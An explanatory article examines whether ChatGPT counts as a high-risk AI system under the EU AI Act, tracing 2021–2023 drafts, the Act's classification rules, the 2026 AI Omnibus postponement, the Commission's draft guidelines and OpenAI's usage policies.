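# The claim that ChatGPT is a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act

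## The claim and where it came from

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few AI practices outright and imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. The claim that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, is one of these high-risk systems goes back to early 2023.

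The claim is wrong as a general statement. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ChatGPT or chatbots as a class, and a system becomes high-risk because of the use its provider intends for it, which the Act calls its "intended purpose". For example, a recruitment tool that runs on a GPT model and ranks applicants can be high-risk, while a chatbot that helps people plan holidays is not. However, on 19 May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published non-binding draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The statement that ChatGPT is not high-risk therefore needs that condition.

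### Models, systems and the four levels of risk

The Act separates AI models from AI systems, and only a system can be high-risk. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-4, and people cannot use it until someone adds an interface and other parts. A system is the usable product, such as ChatGPT, which takes input and produces output. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system because it runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes.

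Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an employer whose staff use ChatGPT at work is a deployer. Someone who uses it for personal purposes, such as finding a recipe at home, is neither.

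*AI Act*, the European Commission's public page on the law, divides the rules for AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The Commission's examples of the next level, high risk, are all uses of AI: scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. At the third level, limited risk, the duties concern transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not regulate the lowest level, minimal or no risk.

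This pyramid does not cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rules for models are in a separate chapter, Chapter V. It therefore makes sense to ask which level applies to ChatGPT, which is a system, but not to GPT-4, which is a model. The Act does label the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", a term that is easy to mistake for "high-risk" but has a different legal test and different consequences.

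### When the high-risk duties begin

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to any system in the EU. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, but shortly before that date the EU postponed the high-risk part through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July.

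The new dates depend on which of two routes makes a system high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as employment and education, the rules start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, including the classification rules in Section 1. So even for a CV-ranking tool that plainly fits the Annex III list, the legal effects of high-risk status are a year away.

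The lawmakers' stated reason was that the standards and national authorities needed to support the rules were not ready. Companies were to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents whose followers are presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, and the first such standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Many member states had also been slow to set up their national authorities. Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2025.

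### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

The claim seems to come from earlier drafts of the AI Act. An EU law of this kind starts as a Commission proposal. The Council, where the national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament each settle their own version, then negotiate a common text. For much of 2022 and 2023, several versions of the Act were therefore in circulation, and they treated general-purpose AI differently.

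The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 did not address general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* recounts that the drafters concentrated on applications and left the underlying models aside. The essay comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and that had warned about the gap during the public consultation of August 2021. *The AI Act Progresses Ahead With Approval of Key European Parliament Committees*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, likewise says that the first draft did not cover AI systems without a specific purpose. A test based on intended purpose is hard to apply to a product offered for almost any use.

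The Council tried to close the gap first. France held its rotating presidency in the first half of 2022, and a French compromise text from the Council of the EU (2022) added new Articles 4a to 4c on "general purpose AI systems". The member states discussed it on 17 May, as the news service Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council's full negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), included a revised version of those articles. No draft from either institution came closer to treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. The member states' ambassadors agreed on this position unanimously on 18 November 2022, for ministers to confirm on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, after the text was finished but before the ministers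 met.

Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Such a system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but only after the Commission had adapted them to what was technically feasible. The Commission would do this through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation over which member states keep control, no later than 18 months after the law's entry into force. Every reference to "intended purpose" in the requirements would then mean the system's possible high-risk use. This change mattered because nearly any capable chatbot could rank job applicants or mark essays, so a test of possible use would have covered nearly all of them.

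Article 4c offered a way out. A provider escaped Article 4b if it had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to think that the system might be misused. A provider that learned of misuse on the market also had to take proportionate measures to stop it. It is hard to say how ChatGPT would have fared. OpenAI could have written the exclusion into its terms in an afternoon, but with many millions of users it would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to expect misuse. (The 2026 draft guidelines revive a similar question about exclusions, under a different legal text.)

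The Council proposed applying an adapted set of the high-risk requirements to many general-purpose systems at a later date, with an exception, but it did not classify those systems as high-risk. It also did not distinguish between models and systems, since Article 4a applied even when the "system" reached the market as a pre-trained model. The summary "GPT will be high-risk" therefore greatly simplified the proposal, but it had a basis in the text.

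### The Parliament's entry on machine-written text

A separate proposal in the Parliament came closer to describing ChatGPT's main activity. The Act's co-rapporteurs, the MEPs who led the work on it and drafted the committee position, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, Aleksandr Tiulkanov traced the proposal to amendments 3237 and 3238, two of the several thousand that MEPs had tabled. Amendment 3237, from Tudorache and colleagues, would have expanded Annex III to include systems intended to generate, from limited human input, complex text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Its examples included news and opinion articles.

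This wording also predates ChatGPT. OpenAI objected to the same phrase in a seven-page White Paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. The journalist Billy Perrigo obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it with his TIME article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI wrote that the amendment might "inadvertently" make its models high-risk and recommended scrapping it. It argued that labelling AI-generated content and telling users that they were talking to a machine would be enough. It also objected to the Council's approach, writing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. Three OpenAI employees had already raised the worry with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022.

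ChatGPT's success revived the amendment. On 6 February 2023 the co-rapporteurs circulated a compromise version of Annex III that included AI-generated text which people could mistake for human writing. MEPs, mostly from the centre-right, complained that the entry would make dozens of harmless activities high-risk, according to The European Conservative, an outlet with a clear political line. The same article quoted Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who thought the entry was too narrow because a rule about text would miss other general-purpose systems that also carried risks.

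Negotiators had deleted the entry by late April 2023, less than three months after it was added. On 11 May the two lead committees approved a text by 84 votes to seven, with 12 abstentions. Euronews (2023) reported that the text relied on transparency for generative models, so that people would know a machine had produced the content. The committees extended the high-risk list to other AI systems, such as those for influencing voters in political campaigns. They also narrowed the test, so that a system in a listed area would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm.

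Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, suggested that OpenAI's lobbying had worked, telling Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The documents show that the company asked and that the wording later disappeared, but they are weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the deletion. The co-rapporteurs put the entry into their compromise text five months after the White Paper, and other MEPs then attacked it for reasons that did not depend on OpenAI's arguments. Microsoft and Google were also pressing for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems. OpenAI may have had more success on a smaller point. It had asked that tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions stay outside the high-risk category, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now judged that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions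 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

### Altman's warning and the final law

After the deletion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the remark that did most to attach the words "high risk" to ChatGPT by name. On 24 May 2023 he spoke at University College London and told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the new law. He mainly criticised the high-risk category. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, explained that the wording at the time "may" require large models like ChatGPT and GPT-4 to be designated high-risk.

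Whether that was right depends on which wording is meant. The Council's position still contained Article 4b, which would have applied high-risk requirements in some form to general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses. The Parliament's committees had dropped the entry on machine-written text and had voted, thirteen days earlier, for separate and lighter duties. Altman had reason to worry, since nobody knew which approach would survive the negotiations. Perrigo's "may" was fair, but a reader who remembered only the headline would have remembered a firmer claim. Within days Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

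The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It used the term "foundation model" for powerful systems trained on large quantities of data and gave their providers a short set of duties in a new Article 28b. Providers would have to assess risks and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative systems would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

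Negotiators adopted the idea of a separate track in late 2023. A presidency note from the Council of the EU proposed distinct rules for general-purpose AI models, with central oversight by a new AI Office, while national authorities would continue to supervise AI systems. The final Act, published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, has this structure. Chapter V replaced both the Council's Articles 4a to 4c and the Parliament's Article 28b. The Act no longer contains the rule that replaced intended purpose with possible use, and Annex III has no entry for systems that write text.

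### How a proposal became a fact

Some reports had already presented the February 2023 proposal as settled. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, a summary of reporting by the Brussels outlet Euractiv, correctly began by saying that the co-rapporteurs had "proposed" amendments, but two sentences later it stated that "A category has been added to cover generative AI systems, like ChatGPT". The category existed only in a draft that two MEPs had sent to their colleagues that week. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members advise companies on this sort of law, ran the same sentence in *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act*. An essay from the same weeks by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, was more careful, saying that the Parliament had "reportedly" suggested a last-minute addition.

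TIME's lobbying story of 20 June 2023 made a related mistake in the opposite direction. It called the Parliament's text of 14 June "the final text of the E.U. law", although the same sentence mentioned a further round of negotiations. The text was the Parliament's opening position, and the law that followed a year later differs from it in structure and vocabulary. Someone who read PYMNTS in February and TIME in June would have been told first that ChatGPT had become high-risk and then that it had avoided that classification, before the EU had decided anything.

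These examples show only how the belief could have spread. None of the reports is based on a survey, and the number of people or companies that hold the belief today is unknown.

The European Parliament's public explainer, *EU AI Act*, contradicts the claim: "Generative AI, like ChatGPT, will not be classified as high-risk." It lists transparency and copyright duties instead. The page is good evidence of how the Parliament understood the bargain, but it should be read with more care as a statement of the law, and parts of it are out of date. It still says the high-risk duties start 36 months after entry into force, a date the AI Omnibus has since changed. It also includes a duty to design models so that they do not generate illegal content, which was part of the Parliament's 2023 position but is not a general rule in Chapter V. The sentence about ChatGPT covers generative AI as a class, whereas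 the Act classifies systems by what they are for. An employer who buys a generative system made for ranking applicants therefore cannot rely on that sentence.

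## What makes an AI system high-risk

The argument that ChatGPT is not high-risk has four premises:

1. Only an AI system can be high-risk.
2. An AI system is high-risk only through Article 6(1) with Annex I, or through Article 6(2) with Annex III.
3. Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose.
4. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for a purpose that either route covers.

If all four hold, ChatGPT is not high-risk. The text of the Act establishes the first three. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which concerns how OpenAI presents its product.

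Article 6, which contains the classification rules, applies to AI systems and never mentions models. The Act distinguishes between the two. Its scope clause, Article 2(1), lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose AI models separately, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

On the second premise, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe only the same two routes. The Commission regards the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive. It can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but under Article 7 they must fall within the eight areas already on the list and pose risks at least as great as those of the existing uses. A general entry for chatbots, like the one on machine-written text that the Parliament dropped in 2023, would fit none of those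 areas, so adding one would presumably require amending the Act itself.

### The product route: Annex I

The safety laws in Annex I cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be such a product, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of one. Second, the safety law must require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale, a step called third-party conformity assessment. Manufacturers can certify many regulated products themselves, and the AI in those products is not high-risk under this route. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) add that consumer products are not exempt if they meet both conditions.

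In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that sets an infusion pump's dose would meet the definition, but an assistant that helps a nurse find a page in the pump's manual normally would not.

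### The list of uses: Annex III

Annex III matters more for chatbots. It lists one or more specific uses in each of eight areas. The table gives one use from each area, based on the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

| Area | One listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions from biometric data |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the electricity supply |
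| Education and vocational training | Determining who is admitted to a school or university |
| Employment and workers' management | Filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating how reliable the evidence in a criminal case is |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping authorities examine asylum applications |
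| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research and interpret the law |

Several of these are reading and writing tasks that ChatGPT can perform. However, a system in one of the eight areas must also be intended for a listed use to be high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a university chatbot that answers applicants' questions about entry requirements. The chatbot concerns admissions but is not high-risk, because it has no influence on who gets in.

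### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The third premise depends on how the Act defines intended purpose. Article 3(12), in the amended text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for that use is the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises a tool for ranking applicants therefore cannot claim that it privately intended another use.

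Nearly every entry in Annex III contains the words "intended to be used". The Commission points out two exceptions, remote biometric identification and the handling of emergency calls, but the Act defines the first kind of system by its purpose, and the entry on emergency calls uses the words "intended to evaluate". Purpose also matters under the product route, although the danger from a component's failure does not depend on anyone's intentions. Article 6(1) covers a system only if it is itself a regulated product or is intended as a safety component of one, and a chatbot on a website is normally neither.

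The Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a manager pastes three CVs into a chatbot made for planning holidays and asks which applicant to hire. The chatbot's provider might have seen this coming, but the chatbot does not become a recruitment system. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly after classification, because the provider of a high-risk system has to take it into account when managing risks. The Council's 2022 draft, with its test of possible use, would have worked differently. (The Commission's draft guidelines give foreseeable uses a role again for products offered for almost anything, which is why the fourth premise is hard to settle.)

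A provider must make this assessment before it releases the system. A CV-ranking tool can therefore be high-risk before any employer has used it.

### The four exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system out of the high-risk category even though its purpose is on the Annex III list. These exceptions do not apply to the product route. The system must meet one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates with examples:

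- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by the level of study applied for.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, such as checking a teacher's completed exam paper for ambiguous wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a sudden change in how a teacher grades, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
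- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing application files.

All four exemptions are for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The Commission wants them read narrowly. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" already makes a judgement, so its task is not merely procedural, and software that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not merely preparatory. Splitting a tool into small modules would not exempt it, because the Commission would assess the combined setup as one system, including when several AI agents work together towards a high-risk purpose.

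Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasoning before release, register the system and show the assessment to national authorities on request.

The exceptions do not apply if the system profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. The rule probably exists because such an evaluation can shape a decision even when the software's formal role is small. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. The rule can also apply when the people being profiled are not the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool checks whether hiring decisions depart from past patterns. It could qualify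 for the third exception, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

### Why human review is not enough

According to the European Commission's draft, a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Human involvement does not change what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight were enough to exempt a system, meeting that requirement would remove it from the high-risk category.

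Human review can still be evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory. But the Commission classifies a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5" of candidates as high-risk, even if they are free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. It is enough that the system "appreciably influences" who gets the job.

Under the draft guidelines, the exemption that Daniel Leufer thought gave OpenAI what it had lobbied for is much narrower than his description suggests, because a system that assists by recommending an outcome remains high-risk. However, only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 6 means.

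### Who takes on the duties

A company can make an AI system high-risk without having built it. Article 25(1)(c), in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk, and it expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider of the high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The clause applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, so the lawmakers evidently assumed that a general-purpose system could be on the market without being high-risk.

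The provider's duties are heavy. The main requirements are in Articles 8 to 15, which Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator, summarises. The provider must:

- run a risk management system;
- use training and test data that meet quality criteria;
- write technical documentation;
- build in automatic logging;
- give deployers clear instructions;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
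- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack.

Other articles require a quality management system, a conformity assessment before release, a CE marking, registration in an EU database for most Annex III systems, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

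An employer that only subscribes to ChatGPT could hardly meet the provider's duties alone, since it has no access to the training data and cannot redesign the product. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving the new provider access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a statement from OpenAI would still have a provider's duties but no right to OpenAI's help under this article.

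It is unclear how little it takes to change a system's purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. The article treats this as a change of purpose by the company. It quotes Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, who sees a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

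A milder reading is defensible because the Act treats use against the provider's instructions as misuse, and if every misuse changed the system's purpose, the two concepts would be hard to tell apart. A company that instructs its HR department to rank applicants with ChatGPT has plainly given it a new purpose, but an employee who does so once, against company policy, probably has not. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, notes that the purpose of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

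### Five cases

The following cases assume that the fourth premise holds, so that ChatGPT itself is not high-risk.

#### Drafting a job advert

The relevant entry, point 4(a) of Annex III on recruitment, lists placing targeted job adverts but not writing them. The European Commission nevertheless thinks a system for writing job descriptions can fall under the entry if it affects applicants' prospects. But if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the software only writes them up, the exception for narrow procedural tasks applies. OpenAI then remains the provider of a system that is not high-risk, and the employer is its deployer.

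The Commission would, however, classify the software as high-risk if the software itself sets the qualifications for the job, because those requirements determine who has a chance of being hired and a system that draws on past hiring may repeat old discrimination. An employer that set up ChatGPT for this purpose would become the system's provider. The draft guidelines therefore meet only part of OpenAI's 2022 request on job descriptions.

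#### Ranking applicants' CVs

Ranking job applicants falls under the same point, which lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates. No exception applies, because a ranking is a judgement about the applicants and normally involves profiling. Software that only converts CVs to another format, or stores their contents in a searchable database, could be exempt. An employer that adopts ChatGPT for ranking becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). If the employer instead buys a ranking tool built on a GPT model, the software company that built the tool is the provider and the employer is a deployer. The point does not cover applicants who use ChatGPT to improve their own CVs, even if the changes help them get the job.

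#### Scoring exams that decide admission

Point 3(a) covers systems for determining admission, and point 3(b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes. The Commission limits point 3(b) to assessments that count towards a grade, a qualification or a similar result, and excludes feedback that only helps students learn. An entrance exam falls within point 3(b). Software that marks answers or proposes grades is unlikely to qualify for the exceptions, even if an examiner checks every mark, because it evaluates the candidate. A program that only averages existing marks could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A university that adopted ChatGPT to mark its entrance exam would become the provider. A student who practises for the exam with ChatGPT at home would not make the system high-risk.

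#### A bank's credit scorer

Suppose a bank builds a scoring system on an OpenAI model and uses it to decide on personal loans. Point 5(b) lists this use but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The bank's system evaluates a person's economic situation, which is profiling, so no exception applies. If it assessed only companies, based on their accounts, it would not be high-risk, because point 5(b) covers only natural persons.

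The bank is the provider under the ordinary definition, not Article 25(1)(c), because it used a model to build a new system for its own use. It is also the deployer, and because the system scores people's credit, the bank must assess the effects on their fundamental rights before using it. OpenAI remains the provider of the model only. Under Article 25(4), the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

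#### A medical device

A manufacturer might put an OpenAI model into software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Annex III lists emergency patient triage but has no general entry for diagnosis, so the software's status depends on Annex I. It is high-risk if it is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Many of the lowest-risk devices do not need one. The four exceptions do not apply under Annex I, but a feature that only adds convenience would not count as a safety component.

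The manufacturer is the provider, whether it sells the software as a device or as a safety component of a device under its own name. Its duties may be lighter than the full list suggests, since the AI Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where duties under the Act can be limited because product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

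## Whether a chatbot offered for any purpose has a high-risk purpose

The fourth premise, that OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose, is hard to check because OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any purpose, and the AI Act has no separate rule for determining such a product's purpose. The Commission proposed one in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines. If the final guidelines keep that rule, ChatGPT may well be high-risk as OpenAI currently offers it.

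Paragraph 12 could still change, because no final version of the guidelines appears to have come out by early December 2026. The consultation opened on 19 May and was originally due to close on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but the Commission later extended the deadline to 23 July. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a response by the European Partnership for Democracy, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final text.

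### The test in the draft guidelines

In paragraph 10, the European Commission repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose and keeps it apart from foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11 it asks providers to describe what their system is for, "leaving no ambiguity", and to describe the various contexts if there are several. Paragraph 12 applies this to systems with many purposes, in three steps:

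1. The provider presents the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions.
2. Its materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission then treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk.
3. If the provider does exclude high-risk uses, the exclusion still fails when its examples, marketing or general presentation promote them.

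The materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, though the Act's own definition mentions none of them. A loose usage policy can therefore make a system more likely to fall into the high-risk category than a careful one would.

Suppose a company sells an assistant "for every task in your business". Its terms forbid customers to use the assistant to rank job applicants, but the exclusion would fail if a video on the company's website showed a recruiter using it to shortlist applicants. If the video instead showed someone summarising a meeting, and the company's other materials were consistent with the terms, the exclusion would probably hold.

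The Commission adds that the rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. High-risk uses of a capable chatbot nearly always meet both conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that an exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough to rebut it.

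In other parts of the draft, the European Commission gives less weight to what a system could do. For example, software for comparing tenders is not high-risk merely because someone could in theory use it to select a self-employed bidder. The Commission also writes that a system covered by the entry on elections must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general-purpose chatbot stays outside that entry if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about candidates and procedures.

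EPD infers that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool. The Commission did not write this, although it would be consistent with paragraph 12. EPD called the point "somewhat buried in the drafting" and asked for an explicit rule. The election example is also about how the chatbot answers, while paragraph 12 is about what the provider writes about it, so a provider could pass one test and fail the other.

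### OpenAI's usage policies

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, contains no general exclusion of high-risk uses. The closest clause forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". By "high-stakes actions", OpenAI means steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. It names twelve areas, including employment, education, credit, migration and product safety components, which cover most of Annex III and partly overlap with Annex I.

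The condition about human review matters most. On its own, the clause permits many of the uses in Annex III as long as a person reviews the result. For example, a recruiter complies with it if she has ChatGPT rank fifty applicants and then checks the ranking herself. In the Commission's view, however, her review does not keep a ranking system out of the high-risk category.

OpenAI has a better argument in the privacy section of its policies, which forbids customers to evaluate or classify people "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data" and gives profiling as an example. This ban has no exception for human review. Read broadly, it covers ranking applicants and scoring borrowers, since both normally involve profiling.

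The ban can also plausibly be read more narrowly. It appears next to bans on inferring emotions at work and on predicting crimes solely from someone's traits, both of which resemble practices the Act prohibits outright. OpenAI may have meant only that sort of profiling. If it had meant to bar every evaluation of an applicant or borrower, it would have had less reason to allow high-stakes decisions about employment and credit after human review.

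The table applies the policies to six uses that the Commission considers high-risk.

| Use | OpenAI's rule | Can customers do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading voters to support a candidate | No political campaigning | No |
| Evaluating evidence for the police | No law enforcement use without approval | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Ranking job applicants | Human review; no profiling | Depends on the scope of the profiling ban |
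| Scoring a consumer's credit | Human review; no profiling | Depends on the scope of the profiling ban |
| Recommending a party to a voter | No specific rule | Apparently yes |
| Helping a judge apply the law to a case | Human review | Apparently yes |

The last row is the hardest for OpenAI. A judge might paste the facts of a case into ChatGPT and ask which precedents apply and how. The European Commission classifies a system intended for this as high-risk and allows no exception, although an ordinary keyword search of case law would fall outside the category. Even a broad ban on profiling would not clearly exclude the judge's use, because it need not involve profiling anyone.

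A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes even one listed use. On the draft's current wording, the case for treating ChatGPT as high-risk is therefore stronger than the case against. This conclusion rests on the texts alone, as no authority appears to have applied paragraph 12 to ChatGPT. OpenAI could change the result by forbidding the Annex III uses, even with human review, as long as the rest of its materials were consistent with that ban.

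OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT would then matter more. DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, but this does not show what OpenAI advertises. Selling ChatGPT to employers, schools or public bodies would not by itself defeat an exclusion, because most of what their staff do is not on the Annex III list. A sales page offering it for a listed use, such as shortlisting candidates or marking final exams, could defeat the exclusion.

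A further problem is that OpenAI may allow particular partners, case by case, to do what its policies otherwise forbid. This includes uses in law enforcement, where OpenAI says it will not support high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment. An article in CEE Legal Matters, written before the draft appeared, discussed whether all of ChatGPT would be high-risk if OpenAI banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. It suggested that the clients' version could count as a separate system with its own purpose. The current policies help that argument because an approval applies only to the named partner, use and conditions.

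### What Mistral and OpenAI have published

Mistral AI's *Le Chat*, a short legal notice, described the company's chatbot as a general-purpose AI system and stated that it was not high-risk. Mistral has since renamed the chatbot, as heise online's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* reported. The newer notice, Mistral AI's *Vibe Work*, contains the same classification. Mistral gives no reasons in either notice. Under paragraph 12, the statement alone would not protect the company, because it does not exclude any use. A supervisor would have to look at the rest of Mistral's terms and marketing.

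OpenAI does not appear to have published a classification of ChatGPT. On its help page, *EU AI Act: OpenAI Resources and Customer Guidance*, OpenAI gives no classification and tells customers that they are responsible for assessing their own legal obligations. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the lack of a published classification is only weak evidence of what the company thinks.

On the same page, OpenAI lists the practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, and tells customers not to use its services for them. The page has no such list for the high-risk uses in Annex III. OpenAI can evidently exclude uses in the Act's own terms, and excluding these in the same way would do much to meet the Commission's test.

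### Arguments over paragraph 12

Without a rule like paragraph 12, a provider could reduce its duties by saying less about what its product is for. A small firm that sells a CV-ranking tool would need a conformity assessment, while the maker of a chatbot that ranks CVs equally well would not, because it had advertised the chatbot for everything. The Commission's rule removes that advantage, though providers can still avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses.

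Article 75(2) of the Act, on how supervisors cooperate over general-purpose systems, gives the Commission some support. As CEE Legal Matters points out, it refers to systems that people can put to one or more high-risk uses, so the lawmakers evidently expected people to use general-purpose systems directly for such purposes. The publication suggests that regulators could cite the provision to argue that a high-risk use permitted in a provider's policy is part of the system's purpose. But the provision describes what a system can do, while classification under Article 6 depends on what its provider intends. Article 75(2) also does not show that such a system is already high-risk, because supervisors might suspect it of breaking other rules in the Act.

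The main objection comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. BSA writes that because no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use, the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems disappears. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

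Paragraph 12 of the draft is about limits in the provider's materials. BSA overstates the requirement when it claims that a system is high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents every such use". A company can forbid a use in its terms even if it cannot stop every customer who ignores them.

The sentence that BSA wants to delete is nevertheless the weakest part of the draft. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it mentions predictable human behaviour only in its definition of misuse. If a use becomes part of the purpose because it is foreseeable and the provider has not excluded it, the two definitions start to overlap. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance made a related point to CEE Legal Matters before the draft existed. She argued that designing a system for a high-risk purpose is different from not preventing some uses, although a provider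 would lose that argument if its own documentation referred to high-risk uses.

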